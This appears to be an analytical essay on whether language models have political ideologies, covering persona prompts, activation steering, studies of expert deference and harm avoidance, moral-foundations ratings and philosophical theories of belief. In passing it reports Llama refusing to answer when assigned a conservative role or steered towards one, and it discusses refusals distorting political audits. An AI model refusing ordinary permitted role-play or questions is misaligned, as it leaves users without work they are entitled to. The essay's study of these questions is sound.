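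The same study assigned political roles. The table restates its results for the largest Gemma model so that every row shows the same direction.

| Assigned role | Left-wing answers on economics | Libertarian answers on social issues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 70% |
| Centrist | 64% | 71% |
| Libertarian left | 84% | 94% |
| Libertarian right | 15% | 70% |
| Authoritarian left | 89% | 47% |
| Authoritarian right | 23% | 19% |

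On economics, the default lean almost disappears under the right-wing roles. A somewhat smaller Gemma model scored −2.73 with no role, 6.94 as a free-market supporter and −7.42 as a Marxist. The free-market role shifted the score by nearly ten points, more than ten times the usual effect of changing the language.

The authoritarian left-winger role is a possible exception, because it changed the model's economic answers but left its social answers about evenly split. Most of the other models showed the same pattern. A better explanation than lasting libertarian values is that the model has learned from human writing which views usually go together. If libertarian values had persisted under the role, they should also have appeared when the model played an authoritarian right-winger, but its answers in that role were mostly authoritarian.

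The test itself may also be at fault. Sakhawat and colleagues found that the Political Compass's social axis mostly tracks cultural conservatism, which a left-wing authoritarian need not share. *Navigating the digital spectrum* describes a reply in which Gemma, playing this role, opposed retribution and argued for rehabilitating offenders and tackling the conditions that lead people to crime, as a real communist might well have done.

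Gemma kept more of its default position in the centrist role. It chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 21 percent of economic statements instead of 61 percent, but the direction of its answers hardly changed. The model may have kept its default values despite the role. It may also have played the role as it understood it, if its idea of a centrist resembles its default position.

### Steering a model from the inside

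Roles and arguments change the prompt. Researchers can also intervene in the network while it produces an answer. As the network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers compare these numbers for liberal and conservative answers to the same questions, average the difference, and add a multiple of it to the activations:

v = average of [h(liberal answer) − h(conservative answer)]

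h′ = h + m × v

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction that separates the two kinds of answer, and m sets the strength. A positive m pushes the model towards liberal answers and a negative m towards conservative ones.

Kabir and colleagues calculated such directions from 874 questions. Depending on the layer they used, they could reduce Gemma's probability of a liberal answer from nearly 100 percent to 45 percent, but Llama's only from 96 to 80 percent. When they steered harder, Gemma gave more conservative answers, while Llama increasingly refused to answer. Llama had also often refused when the prompt assigned it a conservative role.

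Kabir and colleagues attribute the difference to "ideological depth", which they define as the robustness and complexity of a model's internal political representations. To measure it, they used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's activations into many simpler patterns called features. On average, a political statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. Another language model, given only descriptions of these features, could usually identify the statement's topic from Gemma's features but rarely from Llama's. They conclude that Llama refuses to answer as a conservative because it lacks the concepts to do so, rather than on principle.

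This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Researchers trained the two autoencoders separately, and they trained Llama's on the base model rather than the chat model that answered the questions. The feature counts may therefore reflect differences between the autoencoders as well as between the models. Llama's refusals could also result from post-training. Researchers could test this by asking Llama to describe what a typical conservative thinks about abortion. If it answered accurately, a lack of concepts would not explain why it refuses to play a conservative.

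The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how ideological depth relates to resistance to steering. Its abstract associates more distinct political features with lower steerability, but in the results Gemma has more features and is easier to steer. If we go by the results, ideological depth is a kind of knowledge that makes a model better at changing sides, and a deep model need not be disposed to stay on one side.

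According to the abstract, removing a core political feature from the deeper model consistently changed its reasoning on related topics. This result would bear more directly on stable values and come close to the dynamic constraint that Converse described, in which a change to one view leads to changes in others. But the main text gives no results for this experiment, so we can't tell how large or consistent the changes were.

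In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) looked for directions that predict American legislators' DW-NOMINATE scores, standard left-right scores that political scientists calculate from votes in Congress. Steering a model along these directions carried over well to detecting political bias in text but less well to simulating votes. Zhang infers that the model represents ideology in several partly separate structures. If so, no single internal setting fixes a model's politics for every task.

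Steering experiments show that a model represents ideology and that changing the representation changes what it writes, but not that the model holds the ideology. If researchers found a direction that made a model write in French, we would conclude that it has learned French, not that it prefers French. Similarly, the fact that researchers can steer Gemma towards either political side is evidence that it has learned about both.

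To look for a disposition, researchers would first have to measure where the model lies along the political direction when it has no assigned role. They could then cancel that position without pushing the model to the other side. If this removed the lean from its questionnaire answers, advice and essay marking, they would have found a common internal cause of the model's political behaviour. Such a cause would be closer to a held value than anything the steering experiments have shown so far.

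### A dominant persona or a disposition

Even such a result might not separate the two views, because post-training can make one persona dominant. Suppose the assistant persona has 99.9 percent of the weight, so the odds are 999 to 1 in its favour. A cue that changes the odds by a factor of 16, like the conservative cue in the earlier example, would only reduce its weight to 98.4 percent. The formula would still describe a mixture, but nearly every answer would come from that persona, so in ordinary use the model would behave like one with a disposition.

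Training can also give a model a political position that it expresses without being prompted to. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, trained versions of three models for five positions, from the progressive left to the conservative right. The training tasks included answering questions, completing passages from manifestos and interpreting bills in Congress. After this training, naming a model's ideology in the prompt made little difference. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73 to 91 percent.

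This training could be described as giving the models new values or a new dominant persona. We can't use a questionnaire to tell which description is right, because both predict the same answers. Knowing that the values come from training doesn't help either, since people also acquire values from their upbringing. The two descriptions do make different predictions about what happens when another persona takes over.

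| Experiment | Prediction if the values belong to a persona | Prediction if the network has a disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a conservative role and ask about an issue that its description doesn't mention | The answer fits what conservatives usually think | The answer moves back towards the model's default |
| Have the model mark left-wing and right-wing essays while it plays a conservative | Any unfairness favours the conservative essays | Any unfairness still favours the default side |
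| Train the model to change its answers on rent control only | Unrelated traits of people who hold the new view, such as their style of writing, also appear | Changes stay within policies that involve the same values |
| Cancel the internal pattern behind the default lean | The assistant's answers change, but those of other roles stay much the same | Answers change in every role |

The existing evidence only partly covers these experiments. The results from the authoritarian roles favour the persona view, because the answers to social questions depended on whether the role was left-wing or right-wing. A model trained on archaic bird names then gave nineteenth-century answers on other subjects, which also fits the persona view, but nobody has shown the same effect for a policy like rent control.

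*Navigating the digital spectrum* gives less clear evidence from a classification task, in which models playing different political roles judged whether posts were hate speech. Roles that moved a model by several points on the Political Compass had only modest effects on its judgements. The model may keep a stable standard across roles, or judging hate speech may simply depend less on politics than answering the Political Compass quiz does. Essay marking would be a better test because the marker's politics could more clearly affect the grade.

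Models may also hold some values more stably than others. Economic positions change so readily with the role that they seem to belong to the character the model is playing. Llama's refusals, however, continued and even increased when it was told to be a conservative. This is some evidence that the model has a disposition apart from the role, though one to avoid certain subjects rather than to favour liberal policies.

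## Whether expert deference and harm avoidance explain the left lean

A habit of avoiding certain subjects can look like a political preference. If a chat model refuses to demean immigrants and repeats what climate scientists have found, a questionnaire may place it on the left even though nobody meant to give it political views. Perhaps the whole measured lean is a by-product of such habits. This reduction claim has four premises:

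1. Developers train chat models to follow expert consensus on matters of fact.
2. On many disputed facts, left-wing voters are closer to that consensus than right-wing voters.
3. Developers also train models not to demean or endanger people, which rules out some answers that count as right-wing.
4. Once we set aside the answers that expert consensus and harm avoidance explain, no lean remains.

The closest published argument is Hagendorff's *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025). He argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, and that researchers who treat the lean as a fault are therefore arguing against safety training. The paper is a comment with no new data. He defends something close to the first three premises but doesn't address whether harmlessness and honesty account for the whole lean.

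The argument depends most on premise 4, because someone who thinks that GPT-5.5 has a liberal outlook can accept the other three. A model could follow experts, avoid harm and still favour the left on everything else.

### How closely models follow experts

Gürdal and Torul's *Silicon Experts* (2026) compared 15 models with panels of leading academic economists who have voted on policy questions since 2011. The models answered 885 of the same questions on a five-step scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Each model gave the economists' most common answer between 45 and 65 percent of the time. Individual economists gave it 52 percent of the time, and 13 of the 15 models gave it more often than that.

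This supports premise 1 less than it seems to, because each model was prompted to answer as an expert academic economist. A model can imitate an economist on request without deferring to economists when a user asks about the minimum wage.

The models also differed more from the economists' most common answer when the economists disagreed with one another. On the most divisive third of the questions, pairs of economists gave the same answer 31 percent of the time, and pairs of models did so 61 percent of the time. Models that all tried to report the most common expert answer would agree with one another more than the experts do. But the tested models missed that answer more often on these questions, so some of their agreement probably has another source.

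Deferring to economists wouldn't obviously move a model to the left either. Gürdal and Torul treat economists at Chicago and the Hoover Institution as market-oriented, and those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as more favourable to government intervention. Ten of the 15 models were slightly more likely to vote with the market-oriented group.

The reasons the models gave for their votes suggest the opposite. On 346 questions where a simulated interventionist economist and a simulated market-oriented one disagreed, the reasoning of 14 models was closer to the interventionist's. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both the simulated economists' arguments and the reference texts used to score the reasoning, so the votes are better evidence.

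Premise 2 is true of some well-known disputes. Hagendorff mentions denial of climate change and of vaccine effectiveness, both more common on the far right. In other disputes, experts are closer to the right. In a 2014 Pew survey, 65 percent of American scientists favoured building more nuclear power plants, compared with 45 percent of the public, and Republicans tend to support nuclear power more than Democrats do. When the American economists' panel voted on rent control in 2012, about four in five rejected the claim that it had improved the amount and quality of affordable housing. Deference to experts can therefore move a model left or right, depending on which facts the questionnaire covers.

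### Training on truth

Developers usually train for truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness together, which makes it hard to tell which aim affects a model's politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate truthfulness using reward models, which score a chat model's possible replies during post-training so that the model learns to produce high-scoring ones.

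The researchers trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four collections of facts: answers to questions that often attract false replies, claims about people and places from Wikipedia, school science, and 4,000 simple truths and falsehoods written by language models. They trained three sizes of base model on each collection, which gave 12 kinds of reward model. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5, each with a left-wing and a right-wing view on the same topic.

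In 11 of the 12 cases, the left-wing statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left, and *Large Means Left* reports the same relation for chat models and German parties. Fulay and colleagues had removed the few political items from the training data, so those items can't explain the result. They also tested whether the true statements shared some style with the left-wing ones by training a simple model that used only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the lean for the machine-written facts but not for the other three collections.

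The results by topic don't fit well with the idea that truthfulness itself moves a model to the left, although this looks like good evidence for it. Each number in the table is the study's overall effect plus its separate effect for that topic. Negative numbers mean that left-wing statements scored higher. The middle column covers three existing reward models that other developers trained on people's preferences between replies. The two columns of numbers use different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

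| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on truth |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Infrastructure | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |

Truth-trained models leaned left more than three times as strongly on labour unions as on climate change. If training on truth moved models to the left by teaching them to side with scientists, climate change should be near the top of the last column. Much of the disagreement about unions is instead about the proper balance of power between workers and employers. On the death penalty, truth-trained models preferred the right-wing statements, although chat models usually argue against capital punishment.

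Harm avoidance explains the lean of the preference-trained models equally poorly. We would expect training against demeaning replies to affect the lean most on immigration and LGBTQ+ rights, yet the lean was much larger on infrastructure. But GPT-3.5 may have written polite statements for both sides, which would leave little for such training to penalise.

Fulay and colleagues do not determine the cause. They acknowledge that the reward models may have learned quirks of the datasets rather than truth, and that GPT-3.5 may have introduced biases of its own. For example, it could have made the left-wing statements sound more like careful factual prose. Their truth-trained models were also small, and they tested no chat models.

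### When research findings favour one side

A more direct test is to ask models about facts that favour the right. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, used findings from leading economics and finance journals. A model read a description of the setting and had to say whether one thing had increased another, decreased it, had no significant effect on it or had mixed effects. For example, someone who trusts markets would expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while someone who favours government intervention might expect employment not to fall.

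Four language models, which weren't given the results, classified what the interventionist and market-oriented sides would each predict for 10,490 findings. The predictions differed for 1,056 of them. The published result matched the interventionist prediction in 507 of these and the market-oriented one in 371. Two economics professors checked a sample of the classifications and accepted 94 and 98 percent, although they saw each classification before judging it.

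On average, the 20 tested models were right 70.3 percent of the time when the result favoured intervention and 59.8 percent when it favoured the market. The gap appeared in 17 models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the market-oriented findings. The gap ranged from 20 percentage points in healthcare to 1 in trade. When Lee and colleagues compared equally difficult findings from each side, most of the gap remained.

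They describe the gap as ideological bias, but much of it could come from reasonable guessing. The interventionist side was right in 57.7 percent of the 878 cases. Suppose a model knows 30 percent of the answers and guesses the rest, choosing the interventionist side 57.7 percent of the time. Its accuracy would be:

Results favouring intervention: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.577 = 70 percent

Results favouring the market: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.423 = 60 percent

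This model guesses from a realistic estimate of how such studies usually turn out, with no other preference built in, yet it produces almost exactly the observed gap. The match doesn't prove that real models work this way, because I chose the 30 percent figure to fit the data and real models can also wrongly answer "no effect" or "mixed". But matching findings by difficulty wouldn't remove a gap of this kind, because the model would still guess in the same proportions.

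The direction of the errors is a better measure, because a model that guessed in this way would make as many mistakes in one direction as in the other. In the study, the surplus of interventionist errors over market-oriented ones was 2.3 percent of all errors for closed models, such as GPT and Claude, and 7.3 percent for open ones. The base rate doesn't explain this small lean. Most of the original gap is compatible with premise 1, if following experts means expecting what their journals usually report.

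A finding published in a journal is not necessarily the consensus among economists, however. *EconCausal* (2025), which introduced the collection of findings, had three economists answer ten questions for each of its tasks. On one task, they matched the published answer only 23 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for closed models. The sample is tiny, and the questions weren't limited to the economists' own subfields. Still, the result suggests that a model can do well on the test by knowing the literature better than economists do, without reflecting what most economists believe.

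### Moral foundations and harm avoidance

To test premise 3, researchers have borrowed moral foundations theory from psychology. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed it to explain why cultures, and later liberals and conservatives, disagree about right and wrong. According to the theory, moral judgements begin with quick intuitions about a few basic concerns. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) defines the original five, and later versions of the theory added liberty. In surveys, liberals score higher than conservatives on care and fairness, while conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and sanctity.

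In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate 116 short scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Each scene shows someone violating either one moral foundation or a social convention. He compared the ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans from an earlier study.

| Foundation | Main concern | Example of a violation | Models' average rating compared with people's |
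|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Suffering and protection from harm | A boy laughs at an amputee on the subway | More wrong |
| Fairness | Cheating and mutual cooperation | A student copies a classmate's exam answers | More wrong |
| Liberty | Freedom from domination | A man tells his fiancée she must switch to his political party | More wrong |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year | Less wrong |
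| Authority | Obedience, duty and social order | A girl takes the car after her curfew, against her father's orders | Less wrong |
| Sanctity | Purity and self-control | A man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it | Less wrong |

The pattern resembles that of American liberals. Among the models, all from 2025 or earlier, newer and more capable ones generally differed more from the human sample. Kirgis can't tell which stage of training caused the differences, though he suspects post-training because models from the same company gave similar ratings.

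Only part of this pattern supports premise 3. A model trained to avoid harm should take cruelty to an amputee more seriously, but that training doesn't explain why models are more relaxed about disloyalty, where they differed most from people. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers reward. Models may also judge each scene mainly by how much harm it does, and a joke about last year's sales does little harm. But treating harm as almost the only thing that matters is a much stronger moral position than avoiding harmful replies, and many conservatives would reject it.

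Training could also lower the ratings indirectly. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* cites research finding that people who value loyalty and authority more are also more likely to hold benevolently sexist beliefs, such as that women need men's protection. Training a model to reject sexist statements might also make it less like these people in other ways. Nobody has tested this for loyalty.

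In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues gave 90 of these scenes to six models, five times each. All six rated violations of care and fairness as worse than violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity, with gaps ranging from 0.53 points (Grok 3) to 0.93 points (Claude). This alone is not evidence of a liberal outlook, because the study has no human comparison and its care scenes may describe worse behaviour. Kirgis found that people and models rank the scenes in roughly the same order.

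The models' ratings also differed among the three foundations that conservatives stress. Mistral rated violations of sanctity almost as severely as violations of fairness (2.74 and 2.75), while violations of loyalty received the lowest ratings overall. Most models' ratings of loyalty and authority varied more between repetitions than their other ratings. Gemini 2.0 Flash was so inconsistent on loyalty that its rating of a scene in one round barely predicted its rating in the next.

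### What post-training and refusals add

Evidence that harm-avoidance training affects political scores comes mostly from comparing base models with chat models. In the Llama comparison by Neuman and colleagues, the largest change was on a sexism scale, where training against demeaning replies should have an effect. In *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado found that chat models expressed more favourable views of mainstream left-wing ideologies than of right-wing ones, and that the gap was about twice as large as in base models. However, post-training changes many things at once, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of harm avoidance.

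Refusals can make a model seem to lean to one side without changing the positions it would otherwise take. Suppose a model would answer 100 questions with 50 left-wing and 50 right-wing positions, but a safety rule makes it decline to give half of the right-wing ones. An auditor who counts only the completed answers finds 50 on the left and 25 on the right, so the model seems to favour the left two to one. Auditors can check for this by reporting refusals separately, and by comparing how often the model refuses requests for equally offensive statements about groups associated with each side.

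Rozado ran a similar comparison by asking models about left and right extremism in prompts that were otherwise identical. On a scale from −1 to 1, the chat models' average sentiment was −0.77 towards the far right and 0.06 towards the far left. Avoiding praise for violent movements could explain the negative sentiment towards the far right, but a model that applied the same rule to both sides would hardly be neutral about the far left, unless it took "far left" to mean something much milder. Base models were also more negative towards the far right (−0.46, compared with −0.18 for the far left), so post-training seems to have widened an existing difference.

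A developer could test the effect of harm avoidance separately by training two copies of the same base model, one with the examples about demeaning or dangerous replies and one without. If both copies took the same positions on taxes and differed only on questions about vulnerable groups, harm training would explain only a limited part of the lean.

### Questions that separate the explanations

Many audit questions can't test premise 4 because every explanation predicts the same answer. The table shows where their predictions differ. "Avoiding harm" here means only that the reply itself shouldn't demean or endanger anyone.

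| Question | Following experts | Avoiding harm | A left-wing outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are humans warming the climate? | Yes | No prediction | Yes |
| Is a certain immigrant group lazy? | No | No | No |
| Does rent control improve the supply of affordable housing? | No | No prediction | Probably yes |
| Should the country build more nuclear plants? | Probably yes | No prediction | Probably no |
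| Should the state execute murderers? | No prediction | No prediction | No |
| Should the top tax rate rise? | No prediction | No prediction | Yes |

Rozado's results on rent control count against the claim that the left lean reduces to expert deference and harm avoidance. He collected 14,400 policy recommendations for the European Union from 24 older models, and another language model classified over 80 percent of the chat models' recommendations as left-leaning. The chat models emphasised "rent control" among other terms in their housing recommendations. "Nuclear energy" was not among their most frequent terms on energy, although it was for a model he had trained to be right-wing.

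However, a request for recommendations may itself favour the left. A reader commenting on Rozado's article points out that people who write policy recommendations tend to want governments to do more. A model may also omit nuclear power from its recommendations without rejecting it.

A voter can agree with economists that rent control reduces the supply of housing and still support it because it protects current tenants from losing their homes. Auditors should therefore ask models separately about the policy's effects and about whether to adopt it. An answer that rent control increases supply departs from expert opinion. Recommending rent control while acknowledging that it reduces supply is consistent with expert opinion on the facts, but gives tenants' interests more weight than most economists would.

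Trade would be a useful test case because support for tariffs no longer follows the old party lines. Most economists oppose tariffs, which once put them closer to Republicans and now often puts them closer to Democrats. In the study by Lee and colleagues, accuracy was nearly equal on both sides of trade questions, which is consistent with deference to experts. But it may also mean that models have absorbed less of a partisan pattern on trade. A good test would compare a model's answers on several kinds of tariff with a documented consensus among economists.

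The death penalty is closer to a pure question of values. Research on deterrence, costs and wrongful convictions is relevant, but people who agree on all of it can still disagree about whether murderers deserve to die. Harrison quotes an answer that an Alibaba model gave in the study by Hall, Westwood and Grimmer. The answer supported abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable, and it mentioned neither the victims' families nor possible deterrence. Users saw it as left-leaning. In the Washington Post's test, GPT-5.5's answers matched the left's position on both the death penalty and taxes.

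A defender of the reduction claim could count opposition to execution as harm avoidance, but that would change the meaning of premise 3, because an argument for the death penalty neither demeans nor endangers its reader. If "harm avoidance" includes supporting policies that reduce harm, the model must decide whose harm matters and what causes it. A supporter of the death penalty, for example, may believe that it prevents murders. Supporters of nearly every political position claim that it would prevent some harm, so on this reading premise 3 would no longer distinguish harm avoidance from political judgement.

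Differences between companies' models also count against premise 4 and against Hagendorff's claim that the lean is inevitable. According to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, participants in the same study saw OpenAI's o3 as leaning left on 27 of 30 topics and neutral on three. They saw a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as leaning left on six topics, right on three and neutral on 21. Both companies want their models to be accurate and to avoid harmful replies. Gemini may have absorbed the same preferences as o3 and merely learned to present both sides. Even so, a company can evidently pursue accuracy and harm avoidance without making its model side with the left on most contested questions.

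### A decomposition with invented numbers

We can estimate how much of a lean the two norms explain by sorting the questions and comparing a model's answers with those of an imaginary model that follows these norms but has no other leaning. The numbers below are invented.

| Kind of question | Number of questions | Left and right answers expected from the two norms | Left and right answers given |
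|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree with the left | 30 | 27 and 3 | 27 and 3 |
| Experts agree with the right | 10 | 1 and 9 | 5 and 5 |
| The right-wing answer would demean or endanger people | 20 | 19 and 1 | 19 and 1 |
| Neither norm applies | 40 | 20 and 20 | 26 and 14 |
| Total | 100 | 67 and 33 | 77 and 23 |

The model gives 54 more left-wing answers than right-wing ones. The two norms account for 34 of these. Of the remaining 20, 8 come from questions on which the experts agree with the right, and 12 come from questions to which neither norm applies. In this example, premises 1 to 3 are largely true and premise 4 is false.

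The choice of questions has a large effect on the result. If experts agreed with the left on 10 questions and with the right on 30, a model that followed only the two norms would give 51 left-wing answers and 49 right-wing ones. It would look centrist, although it would be following the same norms as before.

Premise 4 also needs a definition of "no lean". The table uses an even split as the baseline when neither norm applies, but we could instead use public opinion, which in the United States favours the death penalty. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that political neutrality has no agreed definition, so they prefer to describe the positions that models express rather than their "bias".

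We don't have such a count for any current model. Even if one showed a leftover lean, that lean need not be an ideology. It could come from raters' tastes or from the model adapting its answers to the kind of person it infers is asking. But the reduction claim is that nothing is left over, and the answers on the death penalty and taxes suggest that something is, for at least some widely used models.

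### Who chooses the experts and the harms

Critics of the reduction claim can also object that the two norms are themselves political. Someone has to decide which experts count. On rent control, an AI developer could defer to economists, who mostly study supply and prices, or to public-health researchers, who might study what eviction does to families. Even among economists, choosing those at Chicago over those at Harvard could make a small difference. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall writes that technology executives are in effect left to decide the ideological direction of their models until better tools exist.

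The choice of harms is even more open to dispute. Hagendorff supports his case with studies finding that left-wing governments tend to have lower inequality, less militarised foreign policies and better public health. A conservative could instead list crime, weakened families and lost religious freedom. A rule against harm also doesn't settle the dispute over abortion, because one side sees the main harm as forcing a woman to continue a pregnancy and the other sees it as ending the life of a fetus.

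Hagendorff concedes much of this. He writes that the leading companies' published guidelines omit respect for authority and tradition, and that this omission tilts models' answers towards progressive morality. He defends the tilt because he thinks neutrality would mean indifference to harm. That may be a good moral argument, but it means the lean results from a moral choice and isn't just a side effect of accuracy and good manners.

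A norm can favour one side even if nobody adopted it for that reason. A school that requires vaccinations will exclude more children from communities that distrust vaccines, even if its only aim is to prevent measles. Similarly, a company may want its model to give correct medical information and avoid insulting customers, whichever party benefits. According to Harrison, users in Hall, Westwood and Grimmer's study rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning. Elon Musk markets Grok as "anti-woke", so xAI is unlikely to have chosen its training methods to help the left.

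How well this reply works for a particular company depends on how consistently the company applies the norm. A model that defers to scientists on vaccines should also defer to them when their findings suit the right, and one that won't mock Muslims shouldn't mock evangelical Christians. If the model treats the two sides differently in such cases, the company can't defend the difference by appealing to the norm, and users get slanted answers even if the company didn't intend them.

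Accepting expert deference and harm avoidance doesn't commit us to accepting the rest of the lean. A report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, recommends that models be accurate about facts and neutral between lawful views about values. Developers would still have to decide where facts end and values begin, which is difficult for subjects such as the harms of inequality. But the proposal is coherent, and it answers Hagendorff's charge that critics of the lean must be arguing against honesty and safety. A model could explain what economists know about the effects of a higher top tax rate without insulting anyone, and let the user decide whether the rate should go up.

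## Ideology as a property of the model or a description by its observers

Two people can agree about every answer GPT-5.5 gives on taxes and the death penalty and still disagree about whether it has a liberal ideology. A realist says a model's ideology is a fact about its dispositions or internal states, which observers can get wrong. On the attribution view, ideology is an observer's description of the model's output, relative to a scale and a purpose, so different descriptions may be equally correct. An eliminativist would stop using the word for models, because it suggests things about them that aren't true.

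Auditors rarely say which of these they mean, and their wording can support either reading. In a preprint of their study, Wachter and colleagues preferred to say that ideology is "manifested in" a model, to avoid making the model sound like a person. The published version opens by calling political bias "a latent trait of LLMs". The two phrases are compatible, because a latent trait in item-response theory may be only the number that best accounts for a set of answers. A realist and someone who holds the attribution view would calculate that number in the same way, but the realist treats it as an estimate of something in the respondent, while the other treats it as a summary of the answers.

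### Dispositions and inner representations

In the least demanding realist theory, beliefs are dispositions to act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, in which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if the belief were true. For example, someone who wants plentiful housing and believes that rent control causes shortages will tend to vote against rent control. The theory doesn't require feelings or a particular kind of brain, so a language model could have beliefs in this sense.

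But Stalnaker explains beliefs and desires in terms of each other, so a single answer from a model establishes neither. When a model tells a landlord that rent control causes shortages, it may believe this and want to inform him, or it may believe that landlords like to hear it and want to please him. Only its behaviour in other conversations could show which explanation is right.

Eric Schwitzgebel's theory also counts what a believer feels and thinks in private. On his account, to believe something is to fit the usual profile of someone who believes it closely enough. He describes Juliet, a philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet is surprised whenever a Black student says something clever. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no yes-or-no answer to whether Juliet believes what she argues, and that we should instead describe which parts of the profile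 she fits.

A chat model might be a similar case. Suppose it describes itself as neutral on the death penalty but gives higher marks to essays that oppose capital punishment. It would partly fit the profile of an abolitionist and partly that of a neutral person. If it has no feelings, it would also lack the abolitionist's distress at an execution, so it would not fit the whole profile even if its behaviour were perfectly consistent.

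Representational realists think that having a belief requires more than behaving in a certain way. Jerry Fodor held that a belief is a representation stored in the mind that plays a particular role in reasoning and action. On this view, two systems that give identical answers could differ in what they believe. Goldstein and Levinstein examine language models mainly by this standard. They defend the claim that models have representations of the world against several objections, such as the argument that a network trained only on text can't understand statements about anything outside text. They find suggestive but not decisive evidence that models also have the plans of action that beliefs and desires normally produce.

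The steering experiments showed that political representations in a network are easier to demonstrate than political beliefs. To justify calling a model liberal, a representational realist has to find a representation that the network relies on when it gives advice as itself.

### Patterns that observers can use

Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by assuming that it has them and acts on them sensibly, whatever it is made of. He called this method of prediction the intentional stance. For example, we can predict a chess computer's next move from its electrical state or from how its program works, but it is usually far easier to assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move.

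This may sound as if beliefs exist only in the eye of the observer. Dennett denied that in *Real Patterns* (1991), where he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no policy questions. Listing the answers takes 1,000 bits, one for each. We could instead say "it takes the Democrats' side" and list the exceptions. If that description is right for a share p of the answers, the list of exceptions takes about

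1,000 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When p is 0.9, this comes to 469 bits, so the description shortens the list by more than half. When p is 0.6, it comes to 971 bits, and the 29 bits saved are probably fewer than we need to write down the description. Anyone who knows the Democrats' positions can check the saving, so the pattern is more than a matter of opinion.

Dennett also thought that two observers could find different patterns in the same data. One might describe the model as a Democrat and another as a cautious official who defends existing programmes. Each description could be right about 90 percent of the answers and wrong about a different 10 percent, and Dennett saw no need for a deeper fact that makes one of them correct. This agrees with the attribution view, but only within limits. Two descriptions that are each right about 900 of 1,000 answers can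 disagree on at most 200, so a third observer who calls the same model a Republican is wrong.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into an experiment. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used 16 prompts that asked the model to estimate a probability, make a decision or accept a bet. They then inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, from its replies to some of the prompts and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula was:

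logit P(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z))

Here α and β are properties of the prompt, much as difficulty and discrimination are properties of a statement in the ideal-point formula. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the replies correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

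None of the three areas is political, and each question has a true answer, unlike the question of what the top tax rate should be. Researchers could still apply the method to policy by inferring a model's position on rent control from direct questions, then predicting how it edits a newspaper article or advises a city council. A good prediction would satisfy Dennett. A realist would add that something inside the model must explain the success, and Smolin and Wilder deliberately leave open whether anything does.

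### What the ideology would belong to

If a model has an ideology, that ideology could belong to any of several things we call "the model". In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes our interlocutors as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it has genuine beliefs. Chalmers argues that the quasi-agent is a virtual entity belonging to one thread of conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware that runs it.

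If an auditor presents each of the Political Compass's 62 statements in a separate call, each call opens a new thread. On Chalmers's account, the auditor is then speaking to 62 quasi-agents with one opinion each, and none of them has enough views to make up an ideology. The test score would describe a population, as an opinion poll does. A realist can answer that all 62 threads use the same network, and that its dispositions produce every reply. The score would then describe a single subject that responds to each statement with no memory of the others.

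The choice between thread and network is partly empirical. Smolin and Wilder had a model reason about a case, generated several continuations from that point and measured how similar the beliefs inferred from them were. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, so it is sometimes useful to distinguish the beliefs of one conversation from those of the base model. Researchers could run a political version by having a model reason about abortion in many separate conversations, then generating several continuations of each. If continuations of the same conversation agreed much more than continuations of different conversations, part of the position would belong to the conversation.

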